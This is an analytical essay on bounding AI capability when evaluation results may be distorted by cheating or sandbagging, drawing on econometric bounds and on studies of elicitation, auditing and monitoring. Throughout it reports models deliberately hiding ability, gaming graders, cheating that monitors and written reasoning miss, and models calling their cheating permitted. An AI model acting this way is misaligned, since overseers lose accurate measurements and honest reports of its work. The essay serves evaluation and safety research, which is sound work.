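If the model could have passed every flagged task, five concealed passes would bring it to the threshold. If it could have passed half of them, it would take 30, and if it could have passed none, 55. A reader who thinks that the model cheated only when it was stuck can therefore allow for far more concealed passes on other tasks and still conclude that the model is below the threshold.

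An evaluator can estimate a ceiling on false passes from the share of cheating that the monitor misses. Monitors detected 42% to 65% of the cheating on ImpossibleBench's larger software projects. At those rates, if all 40 flagged passes in the example were cheats, the monitor missed about 22 to 55 others, so the allowance of 25 is near the optimistic end. These detection rates don't limit the number of deliberate failures. To estimate that limit, the evaluator needs to know how much ability the elicitation could have missed.

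Reading unflagged transcripts is a more direct check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a review of about 1,000 runs per model, six for each task. AI models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then check the flagged ones. This review removes false alarms, but only a random sample of unflagged runs can show how much the flagging missed.

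In the example, the five concealed passes that would overturn the verdict must be among the 180 unflagged failures. If the evaluator reads 81 of these at random, the chance of missing all five is just under 5%. Finding three deliberate failures in the sample would suggest six or seven in total, enough to overturn the verdict. The calculation makes the strong assumption that a reviewer will recognise a deliberate failure on reading it.

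### No decline within a model family

New models are usually at least as capable as their predecessors, so an evaluator can use one model's results to help bound another's capability. Manski and Pepper developed this method to study how schooling affects wages. Economists studying that question often compare groups that they assume would earn the same on average with the same schooling, but critics can usually think of a reason why the groups would differ. In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling* (1998; published in *Econometrica* in 2000), Manski and Pepper replaced this equality with an inequality. They assumed only that, given the same schooling, people with higher scores on an aptitude test would earn at least as much on average as people with lower scores. They called the test score a monotone instrumental variable.

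In AI testing, the model's place in its family can play the part of the aptitude score. Number the models from oldest to newest, and let $L_j$ and $U_j$ be the worst-case bounds for model $j$ on the same tasks. If capability never falls from one model to the next, then for model $k$

$$\max_{j \le k} L_j \;\le\; C_k \;\le\; \min_{j \ge k} U_j.$$

The model's lower bound is the highest lower bound among the model and its predecessors, and its upper bound is the lowest upper bound among the model and its successors. In the invented family below, the third model is the one from the 500-attempt example.

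| Model | Worst-case bounds | Bounds if capability never falls |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.35 to 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.60 |
| Second | 0.52 to 0.76 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Third | 0.49 to 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The third model's lower bound rises by three points, but its upper bound doesn't change because the model has no successor. This is a problem for safety evaluators, who mostly want an upper bound for the newest model. A developer's stronger unreleased model could provide one, but only if its score was low enough and did not understate its ability.

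Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, point out that the assumption narrows nothing if the lower and upper bounds both rise from each group to the next. Bounds normally rise this way across a family of AI models, so the assumption helps mainly when gaming or a weak test has left a newer model with a smaller lower bound than an older one. In their study of schooling, the aptitude score did little to narrow the bounds on its own. It gave fairly tight bounds only when combined with two further assumptions: that more schooling never lowers anyone's wage, and that, at any given level of schooling, people who chose more would on average earn at least as much as those who chose less.

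Manski and Pepper also warn that the estimated bounds tend to be too narrow. Suppose three older models have the same true lower bound, and the estimate for each has a standard error of 0.022. The highest of the three estimates will be about 0.019 too high on average, just as the best score among several leaderboard submissions tends to be too high. They describe a correction by Kreider and Pepper, who also adapted the method to misreported data.

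The assumption that newer models are at least as capable as older ones can be tested. If an older model's lower bound is above a newer model's upper bound, the assumption and the bounds can't both hold, so either capability fell or the bounds were wrong. A real fall is most likely in the areas that matter most to safety evaluators, since a developer may remove dangerous biology from the training data of its next model. Small, cheap models also need to be ordered separately from large ones.

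A model's capability can change without a change of name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint (a saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview outperformed the one AISI had tested earlier. The later checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, and it solved the previously unsolved one in three of ten attempts. This result is consistent with assuming that later versions are at least as capable as earlier ones, but an upper bound on the earlier checkpoint's capability would not have applied to the later one.

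### Success does not rise with difficulty

Within a single test, the evaluator can compare tasks instead of models. If a model passes harder tasks no more often than easier ones, its pass rate on the easier tasks is an upper bound on its pass rate on the harder ones. Suppose the 500 tasks fall into three groups, and most of the flagged attempts were on hard tasks.

| Tasks | Attempts | Unflagged passes | Flagged attempts | Worst-case bounds | Bounds if success never rises with difficulty |
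|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 155 | 5 | 0.78 to 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| Medium | 150 | 65 | 5 | 0.43 to 0.47 | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| Hard | 150 | 50 | 40 | 0.33 to 0.60 | 0.33 to 0.47 |
| All | 500 | 270 | 50 | 0.54 to 0.64 | 0.54 to 0.60 |

If we assume that the model's honest pass rate is no higher on hard tasks than on medium ones, the upper limit for hard tasks falls from 60% to 47%, which is the limit for medium tasks. The upper bound for the whole test then falls from 0.64 to 0.60, and the number of concealed passes needed to reach the threshold rises from five to 13.

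The same comparison can expose gaming before anyone reads a transcript. Suppose 35 of the flagged attempts on hard tasks and three of those on medium tasks were recorded as passes. The recorded pass rates are then 57% on hard tasks and 45% on medium ones. That gap is about two standard errors, so it could be luck, but it is a good reason to read the transcripts from hard tasks first. A model that cheats equally often at every difficulty would not produce such a gap.

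The difficulty labels are the weak point, because evaluators usually rank tasks by how long they take a skilled person. AISI observes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at about another third. The time a person needs leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model, so the assumption is believable only for averages over many tasks.

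Molinari's distinction is useful here too, because an evaluator can use models whose transcripts look clean to test the assumption that success does not rise with task length. Fithian's analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems gives the assumption some support. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a problem for METR's fitted curve but not for this assumption, which only rules out a rise. There is too little data on the longest tasks to tell whether it holds there. AISI's cybersecurity suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. This could mean that the model has no trouble with long tasks or that these six are unusually easy for AI.

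If a model deliberately fails medium tasks, the upper bound for the hard ones will be too low as well. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging should combine this assumption with a limit on how many tasks the model could have failed on purpose.

### Combining two comparisons

Okamoto and Ozaki (2024), in *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, show when two such assumptions give both upper and lower bounds. They ask, for instance, how much a scholarship helps students who scored well above the cutoff. All of those students received it, so nobody knows what they would have earned without it. If earnings without a scholarship never fall as scores rise, they would have earned at least as much as students at the cutoff would without one, but this assumption gives no upper bound.

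Suppose a second group of students faces a higher cutoff, so some of them have the same scores as scholarship holders in the first group but no scholarship. If students in the second group would earn at least as much as those in the first at any given score, their earnings provide the missing upper bound. If they would earn less, their earnings provide only another lower bound. Okamoto and Ozaki therefore get two-sided bounds when the two assumptions are aligned and one-sided bounds when they are opposed.

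The last two assumptions can give an evaluator an aligned pair of bounds on the new model's success rate on the hard tasks. The previous model's results on those tasks give the lower bound, and the new model's results on the medium tasks give the upper bound. If the previous model honestly passed 57 of the 150 hard tasks, or 38%, the new model's rate on them is between 38% and 47%. Its capability on the whole test is then between 0.55 and 0.60. Replacing the medium tasks with extremely hard ones would remove the upper bound, because success on those would only give a second lower bound.

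Okamoto and Ozaki's two-sided bounds don't require the outcome to have a minimum or maximum. An evaluator could therefore use an aligned pair for tasks like METR's speedrun, where worst-case bounds on the average are infinite.

### A fresh private test

If a developer has trained on a public test, the evaluator can write new questions and keep them secret. Let $S$ be the public score and $F$ the score on the fresh test. If the two tests are equally hard and nobody has gamed the fresh one, then $C = F$ and the public score is too high by $S - F$. Nobody can match difficulty perfectly, so it is better to allow for a mismatch of up to $\delta$ in either direction:

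$$F - \delta \le C \le F + \delta.$$

If a model scores 0.80 on the public test and 0.72 on a fresh test, and the fresh score may differ from true capability by up to 0.03, then true capability is between 0.69 and 0.75. Gaming has therefore raised the public score by 0.05 to 0.11.

In the best-known comparison, from 2024, the company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of 1,000 school arithmetic problems, to mirror the public benchmark GSM8K. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the two sets matched on how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, but the leading families showed little or no gap. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorisation.

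That correlation is not conclusive. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the comparison cannot separate the effect of leaked questions from other explanations. GSM1k may have been harder in a way that the matching missed, or models may have learned GSM8K's style without memorising answers. *Excess Separability* proposes checking the match by training a simple classifier to predict which test a question came from, without using any information about the model. The matching worked if the classifier does no better than chance, and if it does much better, the features it relied on show where the tests differ.

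Sampling error also limits how small an inflation a fresh test can detect. With 1,000 questions in each test and scores near 80%, the gap between the two scores has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points, so an inflation of 2 points would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

More recent comparisons suggest that inflation depends on how old and well known the test is. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tested models on existing questions rewritten with different content but the same answers. Accuracy fell by 5% on a selection from BIG-Bench Hard, which dates from 2022. The drop was negligible on LogicBench, from mid-2024, and there was none on NLR-BIRD, from November 2025. If rewriting had made the questions harder, scores should have dropped on the newest test too. However, the comparison covers only three tests of different kinds, and the oldest may have been more sensitive to rewriting for other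 reasons.

Deliberate training can produce a far larger effect. *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then outranked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on those questions, but GPT-4o mini was ahead again on 100 fresh questions testing the same ability.

A model can score lower on a private test because the test differs from its training data, even if no questions leaked. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) examines its own team's winning entry on a Turkish speech recognition leaderboard. The team had trained the model on 997 hours of speech, and it came first on every test set that resembled this material. It came fourth on a private set of noisy recordings, but also on a public set of synthetic speech, and the training material covered neither. The model had become good at a narrow range of speech,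 but comparing only its public and private scores could have made this look like a leak.

Many successor tests are harder on purpose, which makes them unsuitable for measuring score inflation. Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, reports a drop from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on its successor, SWE-bench Pro. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, scores fell from 84.6% on the second version to 0.37% on the third. The third version tests something structurally new, so we can't attribute the 84-point drop to gaming. Paul also found that the ranking of models hardly changed when researchers reworded questions, so a leaderboard can rank models correctly even if every score on it is too high.

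A private test also goes stale. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes tests that researchers rebuild from each six months of new scientific papers, with 1,107 questions in one of the 2025 editions. That keeps out old training data, but questions about new papers are not matched in difficulty to any particular public benchmark. The main score also leaves out empty answers, which relies on the same assumption as discarding flagged attempts. In a safety test, a model could exploit this by staying silent. (The researchers do mark models that often give empty answers.)

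Without a fresh test, the evaluator can look for leaked questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models (models before their final rounds of training) reproduce complete test questions and answers from 20 benchmarks. Giving no credit for the leaked questions substantially lowered some scores and changed the ranking. As with flagged attempts, giving no credit yields only the lower bound.

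A fresh test removes only the inflation that comes from knowing the old questions. A model that exploits a faulty grader will do so again if the new test has the same fault. A model that hides its ability can do so on both tests, in which case the two scores may agree closely and both be too low.

### Staying on the trend

Evaluators may also assume that a new model will be about as capable as the trend among earlier models predicts. If the trend predicts $T$ and the margin is $m$, then

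$$T - m \le C \le T + m.$$

This gives the newest model an upper bound without any new test, which makes it attractive. It would have failed badly in 2026.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the November rate multiplies task length by 2.8 and the February rate by 5.9, so an upper bound based on the November rate could have been about half as high as it needed to be. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had good reason to trust its February estimate, since leaving out any single model changed the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But that check tests how well the trend fits past models, and it can't be used to predict whether a new model will depart from the trend.

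Progress on METR's software tasks sped up too. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days) in November 2026.

Even careful forecasters who expected some acceleration were surprised by the pace of progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January prediction that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, somewhat above the long-run trend. The record was then about five hours. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra thought more than 100 hours was likely by December. Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours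 by November, but they used a new and harder set of tasks, so the figure doesn't show which forecast was better. An evaluator who uses a trend has to assume both that progress stays steady and that the test stays comparable.

The choice of models and metrics matters as much as the choice of dates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The assessment drew on results for unreleased models and other internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's threshold for automated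 research applies when progress doubles, which falls within that range, so a verdict based on observed benchmark progress alone would depend on the method.

Outsiders would have had even less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The internal models ruled that out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

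Trends also differ between subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both subjects are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. A trend fitted to programming scores is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can help with laboratory work, for example.

Some evidence does favour relying on trends. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling times changed by less than 10% under every treatment of the human completion times, although counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubts about how long tasks take people therefore don't explain away the acceleration, but the next model may still depart from the trend.

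Gaming can become part of a trend. If every model in a series gains 10 points by cheating, the scores may still rise smoothly, and the trend will accurately predict the next inflated score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looks for one version of this by testing whether scores on one benchmark shift relative to scores on another after the first benchmark is released, as they would if developers had begun training on its questions.

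A trend is still useful for flagging scores to investigate. A score far above the trend is a reason to look for cheating, and one far below it is a reason to look for weak elicitation or sandbagging.

### Ranking the assumptions

The ranks below are judgements, from 1 (most credible) to 6 (least credible). A more credible assumption is not necessarily more useful for a safety threshold. The assumption ranked first provides no information about how much more capable the newest model might be than its score suggests.

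| Assumption | Leaderboards | Safety thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh private test of equal difficulty measures inflation | 1. Inflation is the main worry, and evaluators can check the match | 5. A model can hide the same ability on both tests |
| Gaming runs in one direction | 2. Developers and models both gain from high scores | 3. Developers gain from low scores, but models still cheat upwards |
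| Capability does not fall within a family | 3. Usually true, though training for one skill can weaken another | 1. Usually true unless the developer removed dangerous knowledge, but gives the newest model no upper bound |
| Success does not rise with difficulty | 4. Plausible for large groups of tasks, but shortcuts may have distorted the difficulty labels | 2. Plausible for large groups of tasks, and gives an upper bound if the model isn't failing easier ones on purpose |
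| The gaming rate has a known ceiling | 5. Outsiders rarely see the transcripts they would need | 4. Reviewers can estimate missed cheating, but deliberate failures are harder to recognise |
| Capability follows the trend | 6. Earlier scores may be inflated too | 6. A sudden jump is exactly what the threshold should catch |

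## Using fine-tuning and larger budgets to find hidden capability

An evaluator who suspects sandbagging can try to bring out the hidden ability, for example by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks or giving it more time on each one. If the model then passes 60% of the tasks without cheating, its true capability is at least 60%, but it may still be hiding more. A model that holds back can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability, so test results alone give no upper bound unless the model cooperates, as *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues.

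To get an upper bound, the evaluator has to add a ceiling on how much capability the elicitation missed. Let $E$ be the honest pass rate after elicitation and $m$ the ceiling. Then

$$E \le C \le E + m.$$

With $E = 0.60$ and a threshold of 0.65, the evaluator can clear the model only by defending an $m$ below 0.05. (The lower bound relies on an assumption too, which is that the elicitation revealed ability and didn't add any.)

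### Estimating the ceiling on models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can train a model to hide an ability that they are able to switch back on and measure. They then try to recover the ability as an outside evaluator would. If the model's pass rate before elicitation is $S$, the share of the hidden ability that they recover is

$$r = \frac{E - S}{C - S}.$$

For a model whose true capability is unknown, an evaluator who believes that $r$ is at least $r_0$ can rearrange this to get

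$$C \le S + \frac{E - S}{r_0}.$$

Suppose a model passes 54% of the tasks before fine-tuning and 60% after. If fine-tuning recovers at least a fraction $r_0 = 0.9$ of whatever ability the model hides, its true pass rate is at most 61%. This upper bound reaches 65% when $r_0$ is about 0.55, so to clear the model at a 65% threshold, the evaluator must argue that fine-tuning recovered more than about 55% of the hidden ability.

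*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) measured how much hidden ability fine-tuning recovered in eleven open models. Average recovery ranged from 90% to 103%, depending on the model. Above 100%, the fine-tuned model did better than the same model with its ability switched back on. If a new model were a random draw from the same population, it would have a one-in-twelve chance of having the lowest recovery of the twelve, so the evaluator could use $r_0 = 0.9$ with about 92% confidence.

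But the model under test is not a random draw from that population. When Le and colleagues used a tougher kind of concealment, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden ability. With $r_0 = 0.19$, the upper bound in the example is 0.86 instead of 0.61, and the model's own test results don't show which figure applies. Nobody has tested whether sandbagging that arises without deliberate training is the kind that fine-tuning undoes more easily.

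Le and colleagues also tried editing the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, instead of retraining the models. This worked as well as fine-tuning on the eleven models, but an edit fitted to one kind of concealment recovered almost nothing when they applied it to another. On one model with the tougher concealment, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers scored only which answer the model favoured, but 35% when they required coherent text.

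The formula is most misleading when elicitation doesn't change the score. If $E = S$, it gives $C \le S$ for any $r_0$ above zero, and the evaluator would conclude that the model is hiding nothing. But $E$ would also equal $S$ if the model were hiding capability that fine-tuning couldn't reveal.

A developer could reduce the uncertainty by training a copy of the model under test to hide a harmless ability, then checking whether elicitation recovers it. If it does, the method works on concealment the developer trained into this model, but it may still fail on any concealment the model learned by itself.

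The evaluator's task is easier if the only worry is what other people could get out of the model by prompting it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied 65 versions of a small model in which training had suppressed hazardous biology knowledge. For 64 of them, fine-tuning raised the score at least as much as the best of five prompt-based methods. For 60 of the 65, it also did at least as well as a further method that AISI had kept from most of the team. The fine-tuned score is therefore a cautious estimate of what prompting can achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit. Because all 65 versions came from one model, the five exceptions don't give an error rate for other models.

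### An audit of five models

Evaluators might avoid this problem if they could detect which models are sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well this can be done in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team of three or four researchers prepared five models, two of which concealed ability on at least one test. Another team of the same size had to identify which ones were sandbagging.

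The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and the only model they were willing to deploy was concealing capability. The rules rewarded confident answers, so they may have overstated their confidence. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

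These results cast doubt on looking for deliberate failures in a random sample of failed attempts. The auditors studied the transcripts of one model that was concealing its capability at length and found nothing suspicious. They did suspect an honest model, which was a small, weak model padded to look larger. Its ordinary mistakes looked intentional because they expected more of it.

Fine-tuning was much better at restoring performance than at identifying which models were sandbagging. After fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task, both sandbagging models performed at their full level on that kind of task. The auditors had time to see this for only one of them, and the researchers confirmed it for the other after the game. But the same fine-tuning also raised the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging by 10 percentage points on a hard science test, so a gain of that size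 doesn't prove sandbagging.

An evaluator checking a model against a safety threshold may not need to prove that the model sandbagged. If the model scores 70% after training and the threshold is 65%, it matters little whether the earlier low score came from sandbagging or from poor prompts. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers train models on the tested tasks to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they have detected it.

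Fine-tuning this way requires a correct demonstration of each kind of task. One of the concealing models deliberately underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and demonstrations of other tasks did not raise its score on them. People may be unable to write correct demonstrations for open-ended research. The audit's final game included only two concealing models, both built from the same original model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging may be harder to undo. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that some models trained to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) did resist it, although fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovered the ability.

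### Larger budgets

A model can also score low because the test stopped too early. Evaluators usually set a budget for how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model may process in one attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, in tests with Irregular, an AI security company, recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models from November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

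Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. An evaluator can use such a slope to compute a ceiling for someone with more money. Let $C(B)$ be the capability at the tested budget $B$, and $k$ the gain per doubling. If further doublings never bring more than $k$, then at a larger budget $B'$

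$$C(B') \le C(B) + k \log_2\frac{B'}{B}.$$

In AISI's illustration, the upper bound is 46% for an attacker with 400 million tokens, three doublings beyond the test's limit of 50 million, and it reaches 50% at roughly 650 million. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average with the 50-million limit, so an attempt with 650 million tokens, 13 times the budget, might cost around $130. That is cheap for an attacker with one valuable target but expensive for an evaluator who has to repeat many tasks many times.

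The evaluator can test the assumption about further doublings only up to the largest budget they try, and beyond that it is a guess. The slope has to come from the model under test, because an older model's slope would probably be too low. The calculation accounts only for failures caused by too few tokens, and a sandbagging model can fail at any budget.

It is unclear how far the finding extends beyond cybersecurity. AISI mentions METR results suggesting that the gains may not continue for all software tasks. AISI's own samples were also too small to measure success rates precisely.

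Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless attempts. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for measuring what a model can do economically. The score at that budget isn't an upper limit on the model's capability, because an attacker may be willing to pay more per success. Evaluators should report the budget they choose next to the score, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues for elicitation conditions in general.

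### Giving every model the same preparation

Fine-tuning can also make comparisons between models fairer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that newer models owed much of their lead on two benchmarks to more practice with similar questions. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended this work to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning every model on the same practice material for each benchmark before testing.

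The benchmarks then ranked the models much more similarly. The average Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and $-1$ when one is the reverse of the other, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues measure what they call a model's potential, rather than its performance as released. This measure does not set an upper limit on hidden ability, but it may help an evaluator decide where to look. After the training, one underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70% before. A model that still does far worse on a dangerous task than its other scores predict would therefore stand out. This use is untested because the study included no models known to be sandbagging. The same pattern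 would also appear if a developer had really removed the dangerous knowledge.

Outside evaluators often can't apply the method because many benchmarks come without practice material and some companies don't let customers easily fine-tune their models. The study also tested only fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters.

### Revealing ability or teaching it

In the sandbagging audit, one demonstration raised a concealing model's score on hacking puzzles by about 35 points, although the model had been hiding only 13. The other 22 points may have been ability that the model didn't show even when it wasn't concealing anything, or the demonstration may have taught it something. Teaching was the more likely explanation in another test, a game of tic-tac-toe, because the computer opponent always responded the same way and a model could succeed by repeating the demonstrated moves.

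If fine-tuning teaches the model an ability it lacked, the score afterwards may exceed the true capability of the model as released, and then $E$ is no longer a lower bound on $C$. The size of the gain doesn't show whether the ability was hidden or missing, because the scores before and after fine-tuning can be the same in both cases.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, look instead at how much information the training had to supply. Just before the model trains on each example, they record its surprise at the correct answer, $\ell_i = -\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave that answer. They then subtract the finished model's average surprise on new examples, $L$, and add up the differences over all $n$ examples:

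$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L).$$

The result, the excess description length, is in bits. Suppose two models both start by guessing on yes/no questions, with a surprise of 1 bit per question, and both end at 0.1 bits per question. One gets there after two examples, so its excess description length is $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its excess description length is about 450 bits. The first model probably had the ability already, while the second had to learn it.

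Experiments support the idea that hidden abilities take little training to bring out. *Bits That Count* finds that a single example can often bring out much of a model's best performance if the model already had the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap. The difference between bringing out existing knowledge and teaching new knowledge is sometimes smaller. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned the codes for medical terms at an early rate of 21% per pass through the data if it showed signs of already knowing them, and 10% if it didn't.

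The test can also mistake a newly learned ability for a hidden one, or the reverse. The tic-tac-toe demonstration was a single example, yet it probably taught the models a winning sequence. A hidden ability that resists fine-tuning may look like one the model has to learn. An evaluator can therefore treat fast improvement as a sign of hidden ability, but shouldn't conclude from slow improvement that there was none.

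Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define the difference by what a model could already produce within a limited budget. Training reveals a capability if it makes such behaviour more frequent, and creates one if it brings new behaviour within reach. They show how large a gain the first kind of training can produce. Let $p_0(y)$ be the original probability of a response $y$, $R(y)$ its reward, and $\beta$ the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best response probabilities under that penalty are

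$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of success by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that solved a task once in 1,000 attempts before training would then solve it 96% of the time, even though it could already have produced every one of those solutions.

Whether the model could already solve the task before the training depends on how many attempts it gets. Before the training, it has a 1% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts, and a 99% chance in 5,000. The training therefore creates a capability for someone who can make only ten attempts, but only reveals an existing one for someone who can make 5,000.

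### When the threat includes people who can fine-tune

If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, or fears that somebody will steal them, it matters little whether fine-tuning reveals an existing ability or teaches a new one. An attacker can do the same training, so the model's true capability should include anything it can learn with the attacker's resources. If people can only send prompts to the model, newly taught abilities don't count. They also don't count if the worry is that the model itself might use a hidden ability, unless it could arrange its own training.

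Suppose the model that passed 54% of the tasks reaches 68% after more intensive fine-tuning, and the threshold is 65%. If attackers can fine-tune it too, it has crossed the threshold. If they can only prompt it, the evaluator can't tell whether it has crossed, because fine-tuning may have taught the model some of the ability behind the 14-point gain. Treating the whole gain as hidden capability is the cautious choice, but it will put some harmless models over the threshold. For example, an honest model that scores 58% would cross it with a 10-point gain like the one in the audit.

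Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI studied how capable an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

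Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. In cybersecurity, the gains were within the margin of error, and none of the other methods tried added more than four points. Overall, the fine-tuned model remained below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High level. This result contributed to the decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues list reasons their elicitation may have missed some capability. Their training sets were small and covered the relevant skills incompletely, their tools were simple, and further training on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out might have added knowledge. They don't estimate how many points fixing these omissions could add, so their argument has no explicit $m$ and rests on the judgement that an attacker would do no better than OpenAI. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation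 bound risk?* describes this kind of judgement as a comparison of labour and skills, and here the comparison favours OpenAI. The judgement becomes less convincing over time, because later attackers will have better methods and cheaper computing.

A developer can add safeguards or withdraw access when someone finds a better way to elicit an ability from its model, but only if it hasn't released the weights. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues that developers should do this elicitation testing before they publish the weights.

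## Why the bounds can fail for learned agents

Econometricians developed these bounds for data about people, such as residents who ignored a survey or workers who postponed a layoff. In an AI test, a single model produces all the results, its training has rewarded it for scoring well, and it may detect that it is being tested. The arithmetic of the bounds still holds, but the evaluator also has to make assumptions about the attempts, such as that reviewers catch most gaming, and a learned agent can make those assumptions false.

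### Cheating that nobody flags

In the 500-attempt example, the range of 0.54 to 0.64 depends on reviewers having flagged every gamed attempt. Besides checking what a model did, reviewers can ask it about its actions afterwards or read the reasoning it wrote while working. AISI tried both on its cybersecurity tests and found neither reliable. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted an action, they often said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

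The written reasoning was often silent about the cheating too. Claude Opus 4.7 decides for each action how much to reason in writing, and it rarely wrote anything for the action that AISI classified as cheating. In other cases, a model considered in writing whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. (AISI couldn't see the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so these results come from the other models.)

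A detected cheating rate is therefore a floor, and an evaluator who uses it as a ceiling will get an interval that is too narrow. Suppose a buyer wants a model with a true capability of at least 0.50. The 270 unflagged passes give a lower bound of 0.54, so the model seems to qualify. If all 40 flagged passes were cheats and reviewers caught a share $r$ of the cheating, they missed

$$40 \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

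other false passes. The lower bound falls below 0.50 if they missed more than 20, which happens when $r$ is less than two thirds. On ImpossibleBench's larger software projects, the best detection rate was 65%, so a monitor of that quality could not show that the model qualifies.

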